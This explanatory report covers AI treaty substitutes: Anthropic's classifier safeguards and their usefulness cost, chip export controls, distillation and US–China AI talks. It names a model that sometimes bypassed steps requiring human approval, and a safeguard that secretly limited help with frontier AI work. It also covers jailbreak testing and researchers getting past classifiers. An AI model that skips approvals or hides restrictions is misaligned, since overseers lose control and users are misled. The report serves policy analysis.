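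Confirming that two copies of a model are the same is much easier. A computer can calculate a short code from the weights, and the code will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of them. If inspectors were allowed into a data centre, they could compare the code of the copy running there with that of the tested copy. This achieves little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the approved copy and change it. Restoring the protein models' lost abilities cost $80, far less than the enrichment plant a state would need to make reactor fuel usable in a bomb.

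Finke notes that the more accurately a condition for relaxing a limit targets the danger, the harder it usually is to verify. Unlike a compute cap, a requirement that a model be safe targets the danger itself, but the parties could argue for years about whether a model meets it. Companies with money at stake would also try to pass whatever test the treaty named, even if their models were unsafe.

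Inspectors might do better to check how developers made a model. The safety of a filtered model depends on what its training data left out, and the case for Scientist AI depends on what its training never rewarded. Inspectors could search the data for forbidden material, watch the training run and record the resulting model's code. These checks would provide stronger evidence than testing the finished model, though inspectors would still have to trust that filtering works at that size. Companies would also have to show foreign inspectors their training data and methods, which are among their most valuable secrets.

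## How much usefulness do safeguards cost?

Companies already sell one kind of safer frontier model, an ordinary model with software that blocks dangerous requests. The software makes the model only slightly less useful for most users. The American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and said its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists and security researchers lose much more usefulness, because their everyday work can look like preparation for an attack. The safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model.

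A "safety tax" is whatever someone loses by choosing the safer version of an AI system. Safeguard checks use extra compute and may delay answers. They also block some harmless requests and can cut specialists off from whole subjects they need.

### How a classifier checks a conversation

The main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that estimates whether a conversation is dangerous. Anthropic writes rules for what to allow and forbid, generates example conversations from them, and trains the classifier to tell allowed conversations from forbidden ones.

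Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works while the model is writing:

1. To produce each token, the model computes a large set of internal numbers. A simple formula, called a linear probe, turns these numbers into a danger score.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it.
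3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier, itself a small language model, reads the request together with the answer so far.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The probe takes little compute because it uses numbers the model has already computed. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

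Anthropic ran this system alongside its live service in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would be refused. Some of those refusals would be correct. If, for example, 50 of the refused requests came from people trying to make a weapon, the other 450 refusals would be mistakes.

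Cunningham and colleagues measured how much compute the checks use, but not how long they make users wait. The delay is probably short unless the system blocks the request, because the checks run as the model writes and users don't have to wait for someone to review a finished answer.

### How far the cost fell

Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier safeguard system, which checked requests and answers separately, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That would be 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, but the estimate rests on only about 19 extra refusals in the sample.

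The 2026 paper compares four designs, including its own version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Compute for checking (2025 design = 100) | Refusals per million live requests | Serious breaches per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 730 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 380 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 360 | 8.8 |
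| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 5.1 |

The 2026 design refused 500 requests per million, about a third fewer than the 730 that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the 2025 design. The two papers' headline figures show a larger drop, from 3,800 per million to 500, or 87%, but they aren't directly comparable because the 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts single requests.

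The fall in compute is much larger. The newest design needs 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 one, a 29-fold reduction. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold compares the newest design with the design in its table that uses the most compute. If the 2025 design still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest one would add about 0.8%.

Resistance to attack seems to have improved too, although the rates in the last column are each based on between one and 13 breaches. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest design. None found a "universal jailbreak", which in these tests meant a single method that could get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

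These results cover a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. A filter for hacking or for biology in general catches far more ordinary work. The chance of a refusal also grows over a long session. If every request had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a session of 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one. In practice, refusals are concentrated among certain users, so most people see none while a virologist may see one every few minutes.

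### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic decided a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to about 150 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. On 9 June it released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had the preview.

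When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic told users whenever this happened. The classifiers also looked for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, because that model might have no safeguards.

Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It made this "safety margin" much wider than in any earlier release. In one of its automated tests, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media, though most of the tasks were simple. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

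One of Fable 5's safeguards limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the visible filters, even though they seemed "quite sensitive". It called the hidden limit the damaging part. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and the company apologised and made the limit visible.

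Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the arrangement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

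If Anthropic's account is right, a breach that gave attackers nothing new was enough to close the service for almost three weeks. The company blames this partly on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a breach is. It has proposed scoring each breach on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A treaty that allowed models with safeguards would need a similar standard, or any government could treat a trivial breach as a violation.

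Anthropic chose broad safeguards so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier, then narrowed them. An August update cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

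On 9 November the company released the current pair.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Who may use it | Paying subscribers and software developers | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted for security or life-science work |
| Flagged hacking requests | Usually go to Opus 4.8 | Looser rules for vetted security teams |
| Flagged biology requests | Usually go to Opus 5 | Looser rules for vetted life scientists |
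| Price per million tokens | $8 to read, $40 to write | The same |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both models, so buyers of the guarded version pay nothing extra for its safeguards and lose only usefulness.

### Measuring the loss

Comparing the same model's scores with and without strong safeguards is an unusually direct way to measure how much usefulness they remove. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports both scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. The model scored 60.9% without the strong safeguards (Mythos 5.1) and 55.8% with them (Fable 5.1), so they lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about 8%. In a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) blames anti-hacking safeguards that triggered on tasks that involved no hacking.

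The loss looks larger when compared with Opus 5, which customers already had and which scored 52.3% on the same test. Mythos 5.1 scored 8.6 points higher than Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 scored only 3.5 points higher, so the safeguards removed about three-fifths of the improvement.

In November the gap was much smaller on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Two months earlier Anthropic had put the standard error on that test at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The scores suggest that safeguards reduce performance only slightly on this kind of scientific computing, but they don't show that the loss on programming had shrunk.

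For general work, a guarded model is nearly a good substitute for an unguarded one. Reactor operators who switch to low-enriched fuel accept a similarly small loss.

### What specialists lose

Security researchers lose far more usefulness than these averages. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while Opus 4.8 scored 40%. A researcher whose requests kept going to Opus 4.8 was using a model that scored about half as well.

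Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, so biologists initially got almost nothing new from it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise filter is hard to build because beneficial research can involve pathogens and toxins. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to do parts of their work about ten times faster.

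Some of the people affected weren't doing biology. Rob Patro, who develops software for genetics research, asked Fable 5 to plan how to rewrite an RNA-analysis program in another language. The system immediately rejected the request and offered Opus 4.8. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) concluded that Fable was no use for research-level computer science. Patro later completed the rewrite and had already done similar jobs with Opus, so the practical loss may have been small. But programming for biology laboratories is common, and a filter that reacts to a program's subject will keep interrupting that work.

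A block can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or file can trigger a block. For biology requests, customers may have to pay even if the system blocks Fable before it writes anything, a rule meant to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

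Independent evaluators had trouble measuring how good Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in June that several groups couldn't test the model fully because it refused some questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Anthropic stores conversations to look for attacks that a single request wouldn't reveal. It has since developed a system that keeps the records on the customer's own computers, but in November it wasn't yet available to everyone.

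### Checking the person instead of the request

Anthropic runs two programmes that let specialists use Mythos for some of this work. Security teams and life scientists can apply, and Anthropic relaxes the rules for their field while leaving the other safeguards on. A classifier is given only the conversation, which may be identical for a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, but someone who vets applicants can also consider where they work and what they do. A vetted employee could still misuse the model, or someone else could do so with a stolen password.

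OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's security programme, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's list of test results includes both GPT-6 Cyber and the general GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI, too, seems to have a separate version for security. In that list, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

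Vetted access resembles the critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide, but the treaty's members decided on those together. Anthropic, an American company, decides who qualifies for access to Mythos, in consultation with the US government. In September only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic hoped to add foreign ones.

That makes guarded models a less attractive offer to other countries than the test scores suggest. A government that gave up its own frontier models in return for access to Fable would depend on a service that the US government shut off for foreigners three days after launch. Its drug developers and security agencies might not qualify for Mythos. Fable also blocks some requests about designing AI chips and building systems to train large models, and a country would need to do both if it later wanted its own AI industry.

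### Misuse and the model's own aims

Classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they do much less to stop a model from pursuing goals nobody intended. In June Anthropic expected Fable 5 to behave about as well as Mythos 5 in this respect, because the two were the same model underneath. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 found less misbehaviour than before, but the model still sometimes bypassed steps that required a person's approval. A weapons classifier isn't designed to flag an AI agent that ignores an instruction while writing ordinary software.

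Other monitors might catch that, and LawZero wants to build one. But today's safeguards mainly address the concerns of governments that fear terrorists and criminals. They offer little to a government that shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence, because such a government sees training the model as the dangerous step.

Safeguards also constrain the public more than the states that would have to sign a treaty. Anthropic can run its own model without safeguards, and so could a government that had the weights. The Pentagon has already rejected the company's restrictions on military use. Knowing that ordinary customers get the version with safeguards would therefore do little to reassure a rival state.

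### When the developer loses control

A classifier like Anthropic's runs on the developer's computers, next to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, but a little further training usually undoes this. Filtering the original training data was harder to undo in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

Keeping the weights private protects against this only as long as nobody else offers the same abilities without safeguards. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its order during the June shutdown. They argued that the order disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap. They were objecting to a ban, but the same reasoning applies to a strict filter, which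 inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody when attackers can get equally good help elsewhere.

A safeguard is worth most when one company is clearly ahead, and its value falls as others catch up. Anthropic's efforts to block distillation may prolong such a lead, but they can't stop a competitor from reaching the same level through its own research. A treaty that allowed guarded models as a substitute for unguarded ones would have to bind every developer able to build them. It would also have to stop those developers from publishing the weights, and require them to keep the models on computers where someone could check that the safeguards were switched on.

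## Can shared or monitored computing power replace a national build-up?

Inspectors can check safeguards only on computers they can access, so a treaty that allowed models with safeguards would probably also govern where countries get their computing power. A government that agreed not to build its own large data centres could rent time in monitored ones, buy less powerful chips, accept chips that report their location or use, or own part of a joint facility. American chip sales to China suggest that companies will take almost any computing power they can get, while their governments worry about who can cut it off.

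### Four offers

| Offer | What outsiders can verify | What the user gives up | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented time in a monitored data centre | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long | Some privacy; the owner can end the service | Yes, as a commercial service |
| Less powerful chips | The speed of each chip before it is sold | Speed, electricity and engineers' time | Yes |
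| Chips with built-in checks | Roughly where a chip is; in future, perhaps how much training it does | Some privacy, and confidence that nobody can switch it off | Location software exists; checks on use are still research |
| A jointly owned facility | Whatever the partners agree to monitor | Sole control, and secrets from partners | Among allies, for science; not between rivals for frontier AI |

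Renting is the easiest arrangement to monitor. The customer sends its program and data to someone else's data centre, and the operator bills it by the chips and hours used. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, so the operator is very unlikely to miss it. The operator can measure how much computing power a customer uses without reading its data, so monitoring rented computing suits a cap on training better than a rule about what a model can do.

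Slower chips need no supervision after the sale, but they limit the buyer less than they seem to. Seven chips that each run at 15% of the speed of a better one can do roughly the same work as it, though they lose some time passing data to each other. Limiting the speed of each chip therefore makes a large training run more expensive, because the buyer needs more chips and electricity, but it doesn't set a maximum size for the run.

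A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 17 milliseconds. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be closer than Shenzhen, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays.

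Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most frontier models, has developed optional software of this kind. A bill in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to ensure they stay in authorised places, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Researchers have also proposed chips that record how much training they do, or that stop working in large groups unless their licence is renewed. Such chips would have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, and the millions of chips already in use would lack these features.

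Buyers may see monitoring features in chips as a threat. A feature that reassured the US government about a chip's location would give China a reason not to buy it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied.

### Slower chips for China

Nvidia began designing slower chips for China after the United States restricted exports in 2022. When Washington tightened the limits a year later, the company introduced the H20. Its computing speed is about 15% of the H200's, but its memory is faster than the older H100's, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

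The United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That gave Beijing a strong reason to refuse a chip that its companies wanted.

| Period | American decision | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | Halts H20 sales, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about hidden controls and discourages purchases |
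| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows H200 sales to approved customers | Withholds approval for large imports |
| May to August 2026 | Has approved sales to 10 companies by May | Offers small quotas for training; first deliveries arrive in August |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Still holds back most H200 imports |

The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, and the American conditions on selling it to China were correspondingly strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls such exports, announced them in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips, and they had to check who would use the exported chips, including remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS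 Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of comparable shipments to American customers, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

The conditions also covered models trained on the chips. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists a promise not to transfer those models' weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The chips were made in Taiwan, but each shipment had to go through a testing laboratory in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that chips entering the country for these tests would presumably incur a 25% tariff.

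By May 2026 BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Beijing was now the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval in early November. Officials had reportedly told Chinese companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should run their models on Chinese chips where possible.

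Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

American conditions also failed to keep the chips from at least one buyer they were meant to exclude. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026), procurement records show that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October while on a US export blacklist. The university may have bought them on the unofficial market, in which case the licence conditions never applied to the sale.

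### Did weaker chips satisfy anyone?

Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that doesn't need a special licence, satisfied Chinese companies well enough that Nvidia couldn't make enough of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million, at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia might supply only 5% to 10% of what buyers requested. A later report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the figure at 1%. Chinese buyers still wanted better chips too. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

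Chinese production grew at the same time. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year before. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000 (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by about half as much, though these counts don't account for how powerful each chip is. Nvidia still had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. Nvidia had about 95% before the export controls, according to its former chief executive Jensen Huang.

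The brokerage Bernstein had expected a faster change, predicting that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would reach about 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Some analysts quoted in the article consider Huawei's best chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. But a chip's specifications don't cover its software or its reliability in long training runs. Li (2026) found in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had won most of their home market without displacing Nvidia in the most demanding work.

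The weakness of American chips does not fully explain the growth of Chinese ones. Huawei began working towards self-sufficiency after the United States restricted its purchases in 2019, and Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for years before that. If the H20's poor performance had been the problem, the H200, which is six times as fast, should have solved it, but Beijing held back most of those chips too. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on superior American ones (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

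So a chip can be a good substitute in a company's view and a bad one in its government's. A company mainly cares about what the chip can do and what it costs. The Chinese government also seems to have considered what would happen to Chinese industry if it relied on the chip and the US government changed its policy again.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could avoid some import limits by renting computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold them computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Technopolis News reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China, and some of that training may have happened in foreign data centres.

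Beijing even relied on this arrangement. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

In November 2026 the United States issued a rule to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to avoid existing limits (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule counts chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing them among several buildings.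 Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export rules, or about 760 H200s. MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's training ceiling. H200s calculate at about the same speed, so 760 of them would take roughly two weeks. They would need more than 20 years to match the training run for Grok 4. A Chinese university or small company could therefore still rent a useful amount of computing without a licence, but no one could train a frontier model that way.

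The rule creates much of what monitored access would need, including a threshold, a duty to identify customers, and an agency that can approve or refuse access. It offers nothing in return, though. Washington could grant licences to Chinese companies that accepted limits on their training runs, but the rule's declared purpose is to keep computing power away from them. Beijing would also have good reason to doubt that such a licence would last, because the United States has changed its chip policy repeatedly in 20 months.

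### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can also save computing power through distillation, training its own model on a stronger one's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on two copies of a model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by trial and error, rewarding correct solutions for more than 10,000 steps, and that copy solved 47% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The other copy learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek's own larger model, and solved 72.6%.

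DeepSeek noted that distillation needed far less computing power than the trial-and-error method, but thought that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger starting models and more computing power.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation isn't itself illegal. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official called distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese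 developers said it was one of several.

Distillation weakens an offer of computing power. A country that can get close to last year's best model by training on its answers has less reason to accept inspectors in return for chips. Distillation also makes sharing models riskier for the leader, since every answer can become training material. It would help followers less under a treaty that stopped the leaders from advancing. Followers could catch up with the last permitted model, but they would then have no better one to copy and would need the chips to go further.

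### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Nuclear diplomats have tried for decades to persuade countries that they don't need their own uranium enrichment plants, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. But a country without a plant depends on foreign suppliers and may fear that they will stop deliveries in a political dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created a reserve of low-enriched uranium to reduce that fear.

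The reserve is in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since December 2019, about enough to fill one large power reactor. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. A country that is keeping its inspection agreement with the IAEA may buy from the reserve at the market price if a supply disruption leaves it unable to get fuel elsewhere. The donated money then pays for new stock.

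No country appears to have bought uranium from the bank. But the bank works like insurance, and the commercial market has been reliable, so the lack of purchases alone doesn't make it a failure. A fairer test is whether any country has given up enrichment because the bank exists, and there is no clear case of that.

Iran, the country most people had in mind, was enriching uranium long before the bank opened. In the 1970s it had bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but after the revolution of 1979 it never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as proof that foreign supply can't be trusted. An Iranian government that wanted the option of building a bomb would have had another reason to refuse, because a fuel bank can't replace that option.

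Other governments suspected that the bank was a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. When the IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, no member voted against it, but six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa, which all had an interest in enrichment. To win support, the plan's backers made clear that a country could use the bank without giving up any rights. This assurance helped get the bank built, but it also meant that the bank secured no limits on enrichment.

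The United Arab Emirates did make such a trade. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and gained access to American nuclear technology. The offer looks better to a country that hasn't started enriching. The UAE had no enrichment programme to close and wanted working power stations soon, while Iran saw foreign supply as a trap and already had a large programme.

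Eurodif also shows a risk of jointly owning a computing centre. Iran's share gave it a claim on the plant's output, but the plant was in France. A minority owner of a data centre would be in the same position if the host government cut off access. European governments jointly own scientific supercomputers through EuroHPC, but they share courts and a parliament, and none of them expects the host to seize the machine.

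### Why Europe wants its own

The European Union has little trouble buying chips and already rents computing power from American companies' data centres in Europe, but it still plans to spend heavily on computing centres of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (November 2026).

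Governments want their own data centres partly for jobs and industrial policy, but also because they fear being cut off. Suppose, for illustration, that a national data centre is worth 10 to a government, and rented computing is worth 9 while the service lasts and nothing if it is withdrawn. If there is a one-in-five chance that the owner withdraws it when it is most needed, the expected value of renting falls to 7.2. Renting then leaves the government 2.8 worse off than owning, rather than 1. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June on an American order, which gave foreign governments a reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

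The gigafactories would give Europe only partial independence, since it doesn't make leading AI chips and would probably fill them with Nvidia's. But a chip in a European building stays useful if exports stop, until it wears out or becomes outdated. If a close American ally will pay €30 billion partly for this independence, a rival is unlikely to settle for rented access.

### Trading access for restraint

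Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, proposed such a trade in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders couldn't undercut them. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use.

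That programme helped to create the IAEA and its inspections, but it also spread the means to make weapons. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Access to chips carries the same risk if the recipient can take physical possession of them and later ignore the conditions.

The closest AI example so far again involves the Emirates. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The United States later agreed to much larger chip sales to the Emirates. The known terms concern suppliers and security and don't cap the size of the models the Emirates may train. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners made an agreement with a similar emphasis, to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks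 involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

A bargain that trades access for restraint would probably appeal most to countries that, like the Emirates in 2009, want the benefits soon and have no programme to give up. But it does little for the United States, which makes the offer, or for China, which is building its own supply.

Even willing countries would need a reason to believe the supplier's promise. The fuel bank gives them one by holding a stockpile outside any supplier's control, which works because uranium keeps for decades. Computing power can't be stored this way, because unused hours are lost and stockpiled chips lose much of their value within a few years. The nearest equivalent would be a monitored data centre on the recipient's soil, where a foreign supplier could stop sending new chips but couldn't easily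 take back the old ones. But the recipient could also expel the inspectors and keep the machines, as North Korea did with its reactor in 2002.

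## Would safe alternatives satisfy governments that compete for advantage?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but not to any binding limit on it. A safe alternative would reduce what each country gave up under a limit, but each would still fear that the other will get ahead, a fear President Trump states openly. The US government has also rejected a capable AI model because the developer wanted to rule out two uses. So a cheap, safe alternative alone probably wouldn't satisfy either government, though each might accept a limit that also bound the other.

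### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two results, using the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

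The United States and China can run an incident channel without giving up a model or slowing their research, so neither needs a substitute. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, such as one country taking the actions of the other's out-of-control AI agents for an attack. Talks between the two countries may also help each side compete. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that the talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

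Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

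Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was easy to reach. Governments take days or weeks to prepare a major operation, so asking a person to approve it adds almost no delay. Few leaders would want a machine to start a war without them anyway. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the understanding covers something that neither side seems to value much.

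### What each government fears losing

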